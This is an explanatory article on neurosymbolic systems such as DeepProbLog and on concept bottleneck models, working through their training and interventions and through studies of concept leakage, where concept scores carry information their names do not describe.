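# Neural predicates and concept leakage: what a readable symbolic layer shows when its inputs come from a neural network

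## What are neural predicates and concept bottlenecks, and what do they promise?

Neural predicates and concept bottlenecks are two designs for AI systems that make decisions using named properties of the input that people can understand. In both, a neural network first turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into scores for those properties. A set of logical rules or a simple weighted sum then computes the answer from the scores. Anyone with some training can read the rules or the weighted sum, but nobody can read the neural network in the same way, because it is a long chain of arithmetic over a very large number of learned parameters.

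Neural predicates belong to neurosymbolic AI, the field that joins neural networks to logic. The standard example is DeepProbLog, a programming language built by researchers at KU Leuven, Ghent University and Cardiff University. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues introduced it in *DeepProbLog* (2018) and described it at greater length in a later paper (2019). Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) come from research on interpretable machine learning. Systems that predict attributes first and then the label go back to at least 2009, when researchers used them to recognise faces and animals, but networks that go straight from pixels to label soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks and gave it its current name. By May 2026, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, had surveyed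 more than 100 works on CBMs.

### A driving decision in two parts

Suppose a car has a single rule for braking: stop if there is a pedestrian in the road or the traffic light is red. A perception network maps each camera image to two numbers, say 0.1 for "pedestrian present" and 0.7 for "red light". Each of these named properties is a concept. The readable layer applies the rule to the two numbers and returns a decision. If the car brakes on an empty street, an engineer can look up the scores, see that the one for the red light was high, and search the image for whatever raised it. A single network that maps pixels directly to a braking decision doesn't provide these scores.

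Logic programming supplies a notation for the rule. A predicate is a named property or relation with open slots, such as `red_light(I)`, which becomes true or false once a particular image fills the slot `I`. A rule states that one such statement holds whenever certain others do:

```
stop(I) :- pedestrian(I).
stop(I) :- red_light(I).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and two rules with the same left-hand side express an "or". Classical logic requires every fact to be either true or false, but a perception network rarely provides that certainty. ProbLog, the language that DeepProbLog extends, lets the programmer attach a probability to a fact instead. For example, `0.7 :: red_light(img)` is true with probability 0.7, independently of every other probabilistic fact in the program.

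A possible world is one complete way of settling these facts, together with everything that the rules then imply. The driving program has two uncertain facts and so four worlds:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability of the world | Does "stop" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | yes |
| true | false | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | yes |
| false | true | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | yes |
| false | false | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | no |

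The probability that the car should stop is the combined weight of the worlds in which "stop" holds, here 0.73.

### DeepProbLog and the addition program

In ProbLog, the probabilities in front of the facts are part of the program. DeepProbLog adds one construct, the neural predicate, whose probability of being true is the output of a neural network run on each input. For a yes-or-no concept such as the red light, the network needs only one output number.

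For concepts with more than two values, ProbLog uses an annotated disjunction, which is a list of alternatives, each with a probability, of which at most one is true. For example, an earthquake might be absent (0.4), mild (0.4) or severe (0.2). A neural annotated disjunction has the same form, but uses a network's outputs instead of fixed probabilities.

The published demonstration uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The task is to add the digits in two images, and the whole program takes two lines, shown with descriptive variable names:

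```
nn(m_digit, [Image], Digit, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, Digit).
addition(Image1, Image2, Sum) :- digit(Image1, N1), digit(Image2, N2), Sum is N1 + N2.
```

In the first line, `m_digit` names the network, `Image` is its input, `Digit` is its output, and the list gives the values that `Digit` can take. The network's last layer must produce ten probabilities that sum to one. The second line, where the comma means "and", is the readable layer. Under this rule, `Sum` is the sum of the two images if the first shows the digit N1, the second shows the digit N2, and `Sum` equals N1 + N2.

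Manhaeve and colleagues, in the longer version of their paper, work through the query whether two images sum to 1. The system first grounds the program, which means that it puts the particular images in place of the variables and keeps only what could help to prove the query. Digits from 2 upwards drop out at this step, because no pair that contains one of them sums to 1. The network then runs on both images. In the example it gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1". Two combinations produce the right sum:

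- The first image is a 0 and the second a 1: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- The first image is a 1 and the second a 0: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

They exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to 0.50. The digits that dropped out account for the rest of the network's probability, 0.1 for the first image and 0.2 for the second. Larger programs have far too many worlds to list, so DeepProbLog compiles the logic into a circuit of additions and multiplications that yields the same total. The method is exact but can be slow. Grounding and compiling took about 0.01 seconds per example for addition and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game with four visible cards, although the system can store a compiled circuit and reuse it.

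DeepProbLog uses its rules every time it computes an answer, which is not true of all neurosymbolic methods. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, distinguish DeepProbLog and its relatives from methods that use logical knowledge only as a penalty during training. A network trained with such a penalty then produces answers without using the rules, and those answers are not guaranteed to follow them. Someone who reads the rules of a DeepProbLog program is at least reading part of what computes the answer.

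A neural predicate is written like an ordinary logical predicate but behaves differently. An ordinary predicate works in any direction. A program that stores `bigger(elephant, horse)` can find both what is bigger than a horse and what an elephant is bigger than. Hinnerichs, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, show that `digit(Image, Digit)` works only from image to digit. Asking for an image of a 4 fails because even a perfect classifier contains no model of which images count as a 4. They address this by building the predicate around learned prototypes, from which a program can also generate images. They find the same limit in other systems with neural predicates, including Scallop, NeurASP and Logic Tensor Networks. In all of these, the name `digit` stands for whatever function the network has learned, and the program does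 not define a digit independently.

### Training on answers alone

Each training example for the addition program is a pair of images with their correct sum. No example gives the digit in an individual image, so the `digit` predicate has no direct supervision. Manhaeve and colleagues call its output "a latent representation", meaning an intermediate quantity that is absent from the training data. The network can learn about digits only from the sums, through the addition rule.

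Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the system's output lies from the target. For a correct sum that the program assigns probability P, the loss is L = −log P, which shrinks to zero as P approaches 1. The chain rule of calculus breaks the effect of any network parameter θ on the loss into factors:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂P × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂θ)

The pᵢ are the network's output probabilities for the two images. The factor ∂L/∂P comes from the loss, ∂P/∂pᵢ from the logic program, and ∂pᵢ/∂θ from backpropagation, the usual procedure for working out how each parameter affects a network's output. The logic program uses only the network's outputs, and training the network requires only the derivatives with respect to those outputs. Manhaeve and colleagues describe this as "both sides treating the other as a black box".

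If the right answer in the addition example is 1, then P is 0.50 and ∂L/∂P = −1/0.50 = −2. A small rise in the probability that the first image is a 0 raises P by 0.6 times as much, because 0.6 is the probability that the second image is the 1 needed to complete the sum. The corresponding factor for the first image as a 1 is 0.2. For the second image, the factors are 0.8 for "1" and 0.1 for "0". Multiplying these factors by −2 gives four negative derivatives, so a rise in any of the four probabilities would lower the loss. But the ten probabilities for each image must sum to one, so one can rise only if others fall. The network's last layer, a softmax, enforces that constraint. When its derivative is included, training raises the first image's raw score for 0 and lowers its scores for all other digits. It raises the second image's raw score for 1 and lowers the rest.

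The reading "1, then 0" would fit the label equally well. Its probability falls only because the network already gave it less probability. The calculation never compares an image with its true digit, so where several assignments of digits give the right sums, a network can learn a wrong one.

In the addition experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that classified pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog gave the right sum for 97.2% of test pairs and the ordinary network for 93.5%. With 3,000 pairs the figures were 92.2% and 78.3%, and with 300 they were 67.2% and 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's results varied widely from run to run at that size. The researchers attribute DeepProbLog's advantage to its neural predicate having to learn only ten digits, while the ordinary network has to learn a hundred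 combinations of digits.

Two further results show the benefits of an explicit program. The researchers put the digit network from this experiment, without further training, into a program that adds two-digit numbers, and it reached 93.4% accuracy. An ordinary network trained on 15,000 examples of the two-digit task reached 60.9%. An explicit program also lets people write what they know about the task into it. The researchers replaced a fraction of the training sums with random numbers and added lines to the program stating that a label might be noise. With 80% of the labels corrupted, the extended program still gave correct answers on 73.2% of the clean test data, compared with 46.4% for the original program and 8.8% for the ordinary network. The extended program also estimated that 80.3% of the labels were bad. All these accuracies are for sums, so they measure digit recognition only indirectly.

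### The concept bottleneck model

A CBM splits the task in the same way, but its designers usually have labels for the concepts, and the model learns the second step. Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)). The concept function g, which is the perception network, maps an input x to k concept scores. The label function f maps those scores to the prediction and has no other access to the input, hence the name "bottleneck". Each training example consists of an input x, its true concepts c and its true label y.

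They tested the design on two tasks. The first used 36,369 data points from knee X-rays. The label was a grade for the severity of osteoarthritis, and the concepts were ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as concepts. The bird attributes were noisy, so the researchers replaced them by majority vote within each species. For example, if most crows were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label.

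There are three ways to train the pair of functions:

- Independent training fits f on the true concepts and g on the task of predicting the concepts. The two meet only when the model is in use, and f then receives g's predictions in place of the true values.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's predictions, so that f can adapt to the errors that g makes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. The number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer and no concepts in it; as λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training.

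Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network of the same kind that did not use the concepts. For the standard network, the concept errors in the table come from a linear probe, a simple predictor fitted after training to recover each concept from the network's internal activations. The X-ray columns give the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical size of a mistake. The arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3.

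| Model | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network. On the birds, joint training reduced the loss in accuracy to 2.4 percentage points. These results contradict the older belief that using concepts must greatly reduce accuracy, at least for tasks where experts have already named the relevant concepts.

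The scores that pass through the bottleneck can be hard, meaning true or false, or soft, meaning a real number such as 0.73. In the bird models with sequential or joint training, the label function takes logits as input, which are unbounded scores that a further step would convert into probabilities between 0 and 1. When the researchers trained a joint model on the probabilities instead, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, and they suspect that the conversion makes training harder. Knab and colleagues find that most later CBMs also use soft scores, while a minority use hard ones or a probability distribution for each concept. Soft scores are easier to train with, but they can also carry information that a concept's name does not mention.

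### Interventions

Koh and colleagues most value intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value, usually with the true one, and the model recomputes its answer. In the driving example, an engineer who sees that the "red light" is a shop sign can set that score to 0, which lowers the probability of stopping from 0.73 to 0.1. A radiologist can do the same when a predicted bone spur turns out to be an image artefact.

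To simulate such a radiologist, the researchers took the true concept values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error on the X-ray grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, because its label function had been trained on true concepts. In a joint model with a very small λ, putting in the true concepts made predictions slightly worse, because the label function had learned to use scores that no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after.

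Interventions on the bird models were more awkward. A label function that reads logits has no natural input value for "true", so the researchers set each corrected logit to the 95th or 5th percentile of its values in the training data. They also corrected related attributes together, for example all the wing colours at once. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. The joint model that read probabilities had a higher error before the corrections than the one that read logits, but it responded better to them. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they assume that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

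An intervention changes a concept's value inside the model and shows how the prediction depends on it, but not what would happen if someone changed the concept in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score may well make the predicted grade more accurate, even though treating the swelling would not change the arthritis.

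They also tested the models under a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, then reshuffled the pairings for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the three bottleneck models misclassified between 48.2% and 49.6%. The researchers suggest that because many species share a concept such as "black wing", it appears against many backgrounds during training and becomes less tied to any one of them. The robustness is modest. The bottleneck models' concept error rate was about twice that on the ordinary photographs, and the researchers do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

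### Completeness

So far we have assumed that the concepts are the right ones for the task. The driving rule has no concept for a stop sign or for a police officer with a raised hand. If the training labels come from human drivers who stopped for both, the concepts for pedestrians and red lights cannot account for all of those stops, however accurate their scores are.

A set of concepts is complete if it contains everything in the input that matters for the label. Knab and colleagues write this condition as y ⊥ x | c, meaning that the label y is independent of the input x given the concepts c. Once the true concepts are known, the input can't improve the prediction any further. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. When the condition fails, the information missing from the concepts can be lost at the bottleneck, which lowers accuracy, or it can pass through in the scores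 of other concepts.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) turned the idea into a score, which measures how accurately a predictor can reproduce an existing network's output, or predict a dataset's labels, from the concept scores alone. If the score is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on something that is hard to explain, and this applies to CBMs as well. A high value measured on a network's own soft scores shows that those scores are sufficient to predict the label, but not that the named concepts are. Knab and colleagues note that researchers rarely know the complete set of concepts in advance and have trouble checking for completeness without knowing which concepts the task requires.

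### Who writes the rules and who labels the concepts

DeepProbLog and CBMs differ in whether a person writes the readable layer or the system learns it, and in whether the perception network learns from labelled concepts or only from final answers. A designer can make these two choices separately.

| | Concepts supervised | Concepts not supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Rules given | DeepProbLog with some labelled concepts | DeepProbLog on digit addition |
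| Rules learned | Concept bottleneck models | NSIL, pix2rule |

The top left cell is partly a matter of degree. In one DeepProbLog experiment, the network is trained on pictures of two coins labelled "same" or "different", plus a handful of pictures also labelled with the side that one of the coins shows.

The systems in the bottom right cell are the least constrained. NSIL, from *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022), trains a network to extract latent concepts while it learns the logical rules that connect them to the labels. *pix2rule* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2021) trains a single network from images to labels and then extracts rules from one of its layers.

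Some newer systems don't fit the grid well. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) describes a pipeline of software agents built on vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text together. The agents extract concepts from images, combine them into logical rules and check the result. The concept names come from a pretrained model, not a human annotator. Knab and colleagues report that many CBMs now also rely on language models to propose concepts and on vision-language models to detect them.

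Papers on these systems differ in how strongly they claim interpretability. The DeepProbLog papers promise relatively little. In the longer version, Manhaeve and colleagues complain that deep networks "can neither be understood nor modified by domain experts", which suggests that their own programs do better, but they set out to demonstrate the integration of logic, probability and learning. Papers on rule learners make the claim more openly. Cunnington and colleagues want to keep "the interpretability of symbolic techniques" while learning from raw data. Cingillioglu and Russo say that a user can obtain symbolic rules from their network "by pruning and thresholding" (removing weak connections and rounding the rest). According to *Concept-RuleNet*, its concepts "represent human-understandable descriptions of the images".

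Papers on CBMs make the strongest claims. Koh and colleagues write that their models allow "interpretation in terms of high-level clinical concepts". Knab and colleagues say that concept scores show "not just what the model predicted, but why", provided that the label function is itself interpretable. Koh and colleagues' X-ray model does not meet that condition. Its label function was a small three-layer neural network, rather than the single layer of weights used in their bird model, so a radiologist could inspect its inputs and try out changes but could not read the function itself. When they replaced the network with a linear function, accuracy without interventions stayed about the same but interventions helped less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

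Koh and colleagues say that interventions are valid to the extent that the predicted concepts align with the true ones, and they estimate this alignment by concept accuracy on held-out data. They add in a footnote that if the held-out data are skewed, a network that has learned spurious correlations can still score well on this measure.

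## How can a concept score carry information its name does not mention?

The concept accuracy that Koh and colleagues rely on measures how often a score falls on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5, and ignores how far from the threshold it falls. The label function, however, receives the exact score. Suppose the car's perception network gives "red light" a score of 0.02 on an empty country road and 0.30 on a shopping street full of red signs. Neither road has a red light, so both scores count as correct. But a label function can use the difference to distinguish country from town, and it will learn to do so if drivers in the training data brake more often in town. Researchers use the term leakage when a score carries information that the concept's true value does not.

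Two papers first demonstrated leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found it in models that learn concepts and labels together, and suspected that joint training caused it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) then showed that leakage also occurs when the perception network is trained without the labels.

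### Distance from a boundary

The simplest perception network is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get the logit s = w·x + b. The concept's decision boundary is the set of points where s = 0, which is a line for two features, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for more. Dividing s by the length of w gives the distance from x to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The sigmoid function turns s into a probability and preserves the order of the values, so the distance can still be calculated from the probability. In a deep network, the boundary is curved and the score matches the distance only roughly, but the score still varies among inputs on the same side.

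Each concept score acts like a distance that narrows down where an input lies, and several scores narrow it down further. In a rectangular room, a person's distance from one wall places them on a line, and their distance from an adjacent wall then fixes the spot. A later layer can similarly use concept scores as coordinates to draw a boundary unrelated to the concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues show this on artificial data with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The boundary between the two labels cuts across the concepts, so the true concepts predict the label only moderately well. They trained one network to predict the concepts, with 87.0% accuracy, and then a second to predict the label from the first network's scores.

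| Label predicted from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Concept scores between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Unbounded concept scores | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The imperfect predictions were far more useful than the true concepts. When the researchers plotted the unbounded scores, the plot showed the original data, slightly bent, with the boundary between the labels mostly intact. The perception network had passed the features through almost unchanged. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 distorted the data more and lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Since that drop came from a choice about the network's last step, the accuracy of the whole model is a poor guide to how well the concepts suit the task.

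### Fours and fives

In their best-known experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues took a subset of MNIST with equal numbers of odd and even digits and removed every 4 and every 5. The task was to say whether a digit is even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so a classifier given only their true values can do no better than guess, and its expected accuracy is 50%.

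The researchers first trained the perception network, which had two hidden layers of 128 units, to learn the concepts without any information about odd and even. They then froze it and trained a second network of the same design to predict parity from the two concept probabilities. The second network was right on 69% of test images.

To find out where the information came from, they computed the first principal component of the images, which is the direction in pixel space along which the images differ most. An image's position along that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. This position had a correlation of −0.72 with the score for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the score for "is a 5". The two scores therefore carried approximate information about the position, which happens to separate odd from even among these digits.

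According to the paper, the training data contained no 4s or 5s either, which is puzzling. Taken literally, this means the perception network was trained only on negative examples and could have scored perfectly by always returning zero. The information would then have to lie in small differences between scores close to zero, which a second network can magnify.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, repeated the test in a form that avoids this problem. They trained the perception network only on 4s and 5s, then measured how well its scores predicted parity for the other eight digits. They also replaced the second network with a linear classifier. The concept bottleneck model leaked about 28% on a scale from 0% (chance) to 100% (perfect prediction), which corresponds to an accuracy of about 64%. The effect was somewhat smaller than in the original test but was still present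 after both changes.

Marconato and colleagues explain the result as a distribution shift. Some properties of the images vary during training and others stay fixed. If the fixed ones vary once the network is in use, the concept scores respond to them too. A network that has learned which strokes distinguish a 4 from a 5 will also react to similar strokes in a 3 or an 8. On this account, extra labelled 4s and 5s would not help, because scores that track those two digits better also convey more about digits that resemble them.

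A second test by the same researchers used pictures of simple shapes. In the training images, the shape, its size and its rotation varied, but its position barely changed. The label depended only on position, and the model had scores for shape, size and rotation but not for position. It still leaked 80% on the same scale. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a similar check with artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the label. Soft scores gave high accuracy on these data, while hard scores gave about 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

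### Concepts with no meaning at all

The digits 4 and 5 are related to parity, so the choice of concepts may have helped. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts. They used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and again asked whether each digit was even. For each concept, they drew a random hyperplane through the 784-dimensional space of pixel values and labelled the images on one side "true" and the rest "false". They trained a perception network on these labels, then predicted parity once from its soft scores and once from the hard values. The table gives averages over ten runs.

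| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that reads the pixels directly reaches 99%, and the soft scores approach that figure as concepts are added. The hard values level off at about 78%, still far above chance. A hard value records only which side of a hyperplane an image lies on, but a hundred of these values divide the space into many small cells, and a network can learn which cells contain mostly even digits. Hard values therefore do not guarantee that the label function relies on anything a person would recognise as a concept.

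The same thing happens in current models that take their concepts from a vision-language model. The vision-language model turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the similarity between them is the concept score. Each score is a linear projection of the image embedding, and enough projections in different directions preserve everything in it. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) used phrases sampled from a dictionary as concepts for CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. With 64 random phrases, the model reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a linear classifier on all 512 dimensions of the image embedding.

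They also compared random phrases with concepts chosen by two established methods for finding relevant ones. With 60 concepts, the random phrases gave 89.2% accuracy and the two methods gave 90.9% and 91.2%. Sensible names therefore added at most two percentage points on this dataset, and high accuracy is very weak evidence that the names describe what the model uses. The gap can be much larger on harder tasks. On the 200 bird species, one of the methods reached 65.1% and random phrases reached 52.2%.

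### Joint training and missing concepts

In the parity and random-concept experiments, leakage arose without any incentive. Joint training adds one, because the perception network can lower the label loss by encoding useful information in the concept scores.

Margeloiu and colleagues measured the effect on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts and compared them with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' error was between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 that a joint model achieved with all ten concepts. A single score therefore carried nearly as much information about the grade as all ten together, and the bottleneck hardly restricted the model.

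The sequential models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the tenth. The differences are mostly small, between 0.02 and 0.09, and the researchers judged that the sequential models performed about as well as the oracle and so did not have this problem. But the differences point the same way as the parity experiment.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show how joint training affects the scores. Their artificial task has two concepts, and the label is true if either concept is, just as the car should stop for a pedestrian or a red light. When training gave the concepts moderate importance, the scores for the first concept already separated into groups according to the value of the second concept and the label. When the concepts had a hundredth of that importance, the scores followed the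 label more closely than the concept they were named after. In the driving example, "pedestrian present" would receive a high score at an empty crossing because the light is red. The moderately supervised model had essentially the same concept accuracy as a model with hard concepts, so the usual check of concept accuracy would not have found the problem.

The incentive is strongest when the concepts are incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task from three independent random numbers, x, y and z, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The concepts are "x is positive", "y is positive" and "z is positive", and the label is true if at least two of the concepts are true. The perception network receives seven features computed from the three numbers.

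A model given only the first two concepts can predict the label with certainty when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, the label depends entirely on z, so the model's prediction is no better than chance. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, and a network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached that. Its AUC was 0.875. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

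A jointly trained bottleneck model with soft scores for the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. It had no score or labels for z, so the information about z must have passed through the scores for x and y. The researchers confirmed this by predicting "z is positive" from each score separately, which gave AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. Because z is independent of both x and y, a score that carried information only about its own concept would have given 0.5.

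One remedy is to add an unlabelled score to the bottleneck in the hope that it captures the information the named concepts lack. The researchers tried this and found that the extra score didn't consistently line up with z. Its AUC for "z is positive" averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 across runs. Nothing fixes the direction of an unlabelled score, so an AUC near 0 means that the score tracks z backwards, and the wide spread suggests that it did pick up z in some runs. But the two named scores still predicted z, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Even when the model had labels for all three concepts, each score predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

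Parisini and colleagues describe how this could matter in medicine. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers that. If the biopsy image contains some hint of spread, the model may learn to encode that hint in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who then corrects the grade also unknowingly changes the information about spread that the model uses.

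Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if soft scores predict the label much better than hard scores, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or may need refining. In their example, a fruit seller's customers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. About half the grapefruit and half the apples sell, so the concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" are useless for predicting sales. Replacing them with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple" makes the prediction perfect. An expert who knows the market would have to make that change, because the leaked information is unnamed.

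### Scores that are not correlated

Another idea is to separate the concept scores. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, replaces one layer of an image network with a layer that removes the correlations between its dimensions, then rotates the result so that examples of each named concept score highest along a dimension assigned to that concept.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested the method on images of the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to say whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3" to see where that information would go. In most trials, only one of the two dimensions aligned well with its concept. They reported a trial in which both did, with AUCs above 0.9, and in which the model also passed the other purity tests the method's inventors recommend.

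They then trained a small network to recognise each of the three digits from a single dimension of the whitened layer. Its accuracy was above 95% for every digit and every dimension, including dimensions aligned with a different digit. A classifier that always answers "no" would be right about 83% of the time, because each digit makes up roughly a sixth of the data.

This failure has two causes. First, a dimension in this kind of network is a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image. The standard tests reduce the grid to one number, but later layers can use all of it. Second, removing correlation does not remove dependence. If a is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then a and a² have zero correlation, even though a determines a².

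### Where the perception networks look

If a score for leg colour carried only information about leg colour, it should depend on the pixels that show the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. This happened even on training images whose concepts the models had predicted correctly, and the results were similar for joint and independent training.

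A likely explanation is that all birds of a species had the same concept labels, so anything that identifies the species also predicts the colour of its legs. A network can therefore give a crow a high score for black legs based on its outline alone. The score is then accurate for ordinary crows, but it also depends on other features that identify a crow.

Saliency maps are weaker evidence than the experiments with artificial data. Different methods can produce different maps for the same network, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. A network can also look at the wrong pixels without leaking. If its scores were always exactly 0 or 1 and always correct, they would carry no information beyond the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) later supported the basic finding, reporting that perception networks can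 rely on features outside a concept's region even in datasets with no shortcut that rewards this.

### Two kinds of leakage, defined

The early papers showed leakage by comparing accuracies, without a general definition. Parisini and colleagues supply one, using two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a concept that is false for every image has an entropy of zero. The mutual information between two quantities a and b is the average amount by which learning b reduces the uncertainty about a:

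I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a | b)

Here H(a | b) is the uncertainty about a that remains when b is known. Mutual information is zero if a and b are independent. Unlike correlation, it detects every kind of statistical dependence.

Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and y the label. Concept-task leakage occurs when the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

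I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

The parity experiment is the clearest case. The true value of "is a 4" never varies, so it carries no information about parity. Odd and even digits are equally common, so parity contains one bit of information. The two scores together predict parity with 69% accuracy, so they must carry at least 0.11 bits of that information.

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the scores for two different concepts carry more information about each other than the true concepts do:

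I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

For example, "x is positive" and "y is positive" are independent in the three-number task, so the right-hand side is zero. Their scores are still dependent, because the score for "x is positive" predicts whether y is positive. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so accurate scores for those two concepts will be dependent too, and only dependence beyond that between the concepts themselves counts as leakage.

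*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) both use these definitions. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the second kind, inter-concept leakage, slightly differently, as information in one concept's score about the true value of another. The two versions can classify the same case differently. For example, if the scores for "black wing" and "long beak" both rise in bright photographs, they share information about the lighting. Parisini and colleagues would count this as inter-concept leakage even if neither score carries extra information about the other concept.

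Both inequalities compare only amounts of information, not its content. A score that has lost some information about its own concept can therefore carry other information without exceeding the total. Parisini and colleagues interpret a shortfall as a sign that the model has learned the concept badly.

Mahinpei and colleagues and Parisini and colleagues seem to disagree about whether hard concepts can leak because they define leakage differently. Mahinpei and colleagues are concerned with any information that a reader would not expect from the concepts, and they say that hard values can leak, citing the random hyperplanes. Parisini and colleagues count only what the score adds to the true value, and they say that models with hard concepts and independent training can't leak "by definition". In the hyperplane experiment, the hard values appear to be the true labels of the random concepts. If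 so, ĉᵢ equals cᵢ and the score adds nothing to the true value, however well a hundred hyperplanes predict parity together. Even on the stricter definition, "can't" is too strong, because a rounded score can leak through its mistakes. If the network mistakes red shop signs for red lights, a score of "true" also carries information about being in town.

### What a large weight shows

In the usual reading of a weighted-sum label function, which Marconato and colleagues describe, each weight measures how relevant a concept is to a label, and the weight times the concept's score is that concept's contribution to a particular decision. A large weight shows that the answer depends strongly on the score. But if the score also carries other information that is useful for the task, the weight doesn't show that the answer depends on the concept.

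Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from motion sensors, with "increase in tremors" as one of its concepts. The predicted probability of this concept could be highly indicative of the disease because it also reflects how fast the patients walk or how old they are. A reader could then mistakenly conclude that tremors and Parkinson's go together in the data. The parity experiment shows how convincing such a mistake can be. A positive weight from "is a 4" to "even" would look sensible, since 4 is an even number, and nothing in the model would reveal that the data contain no 4s.

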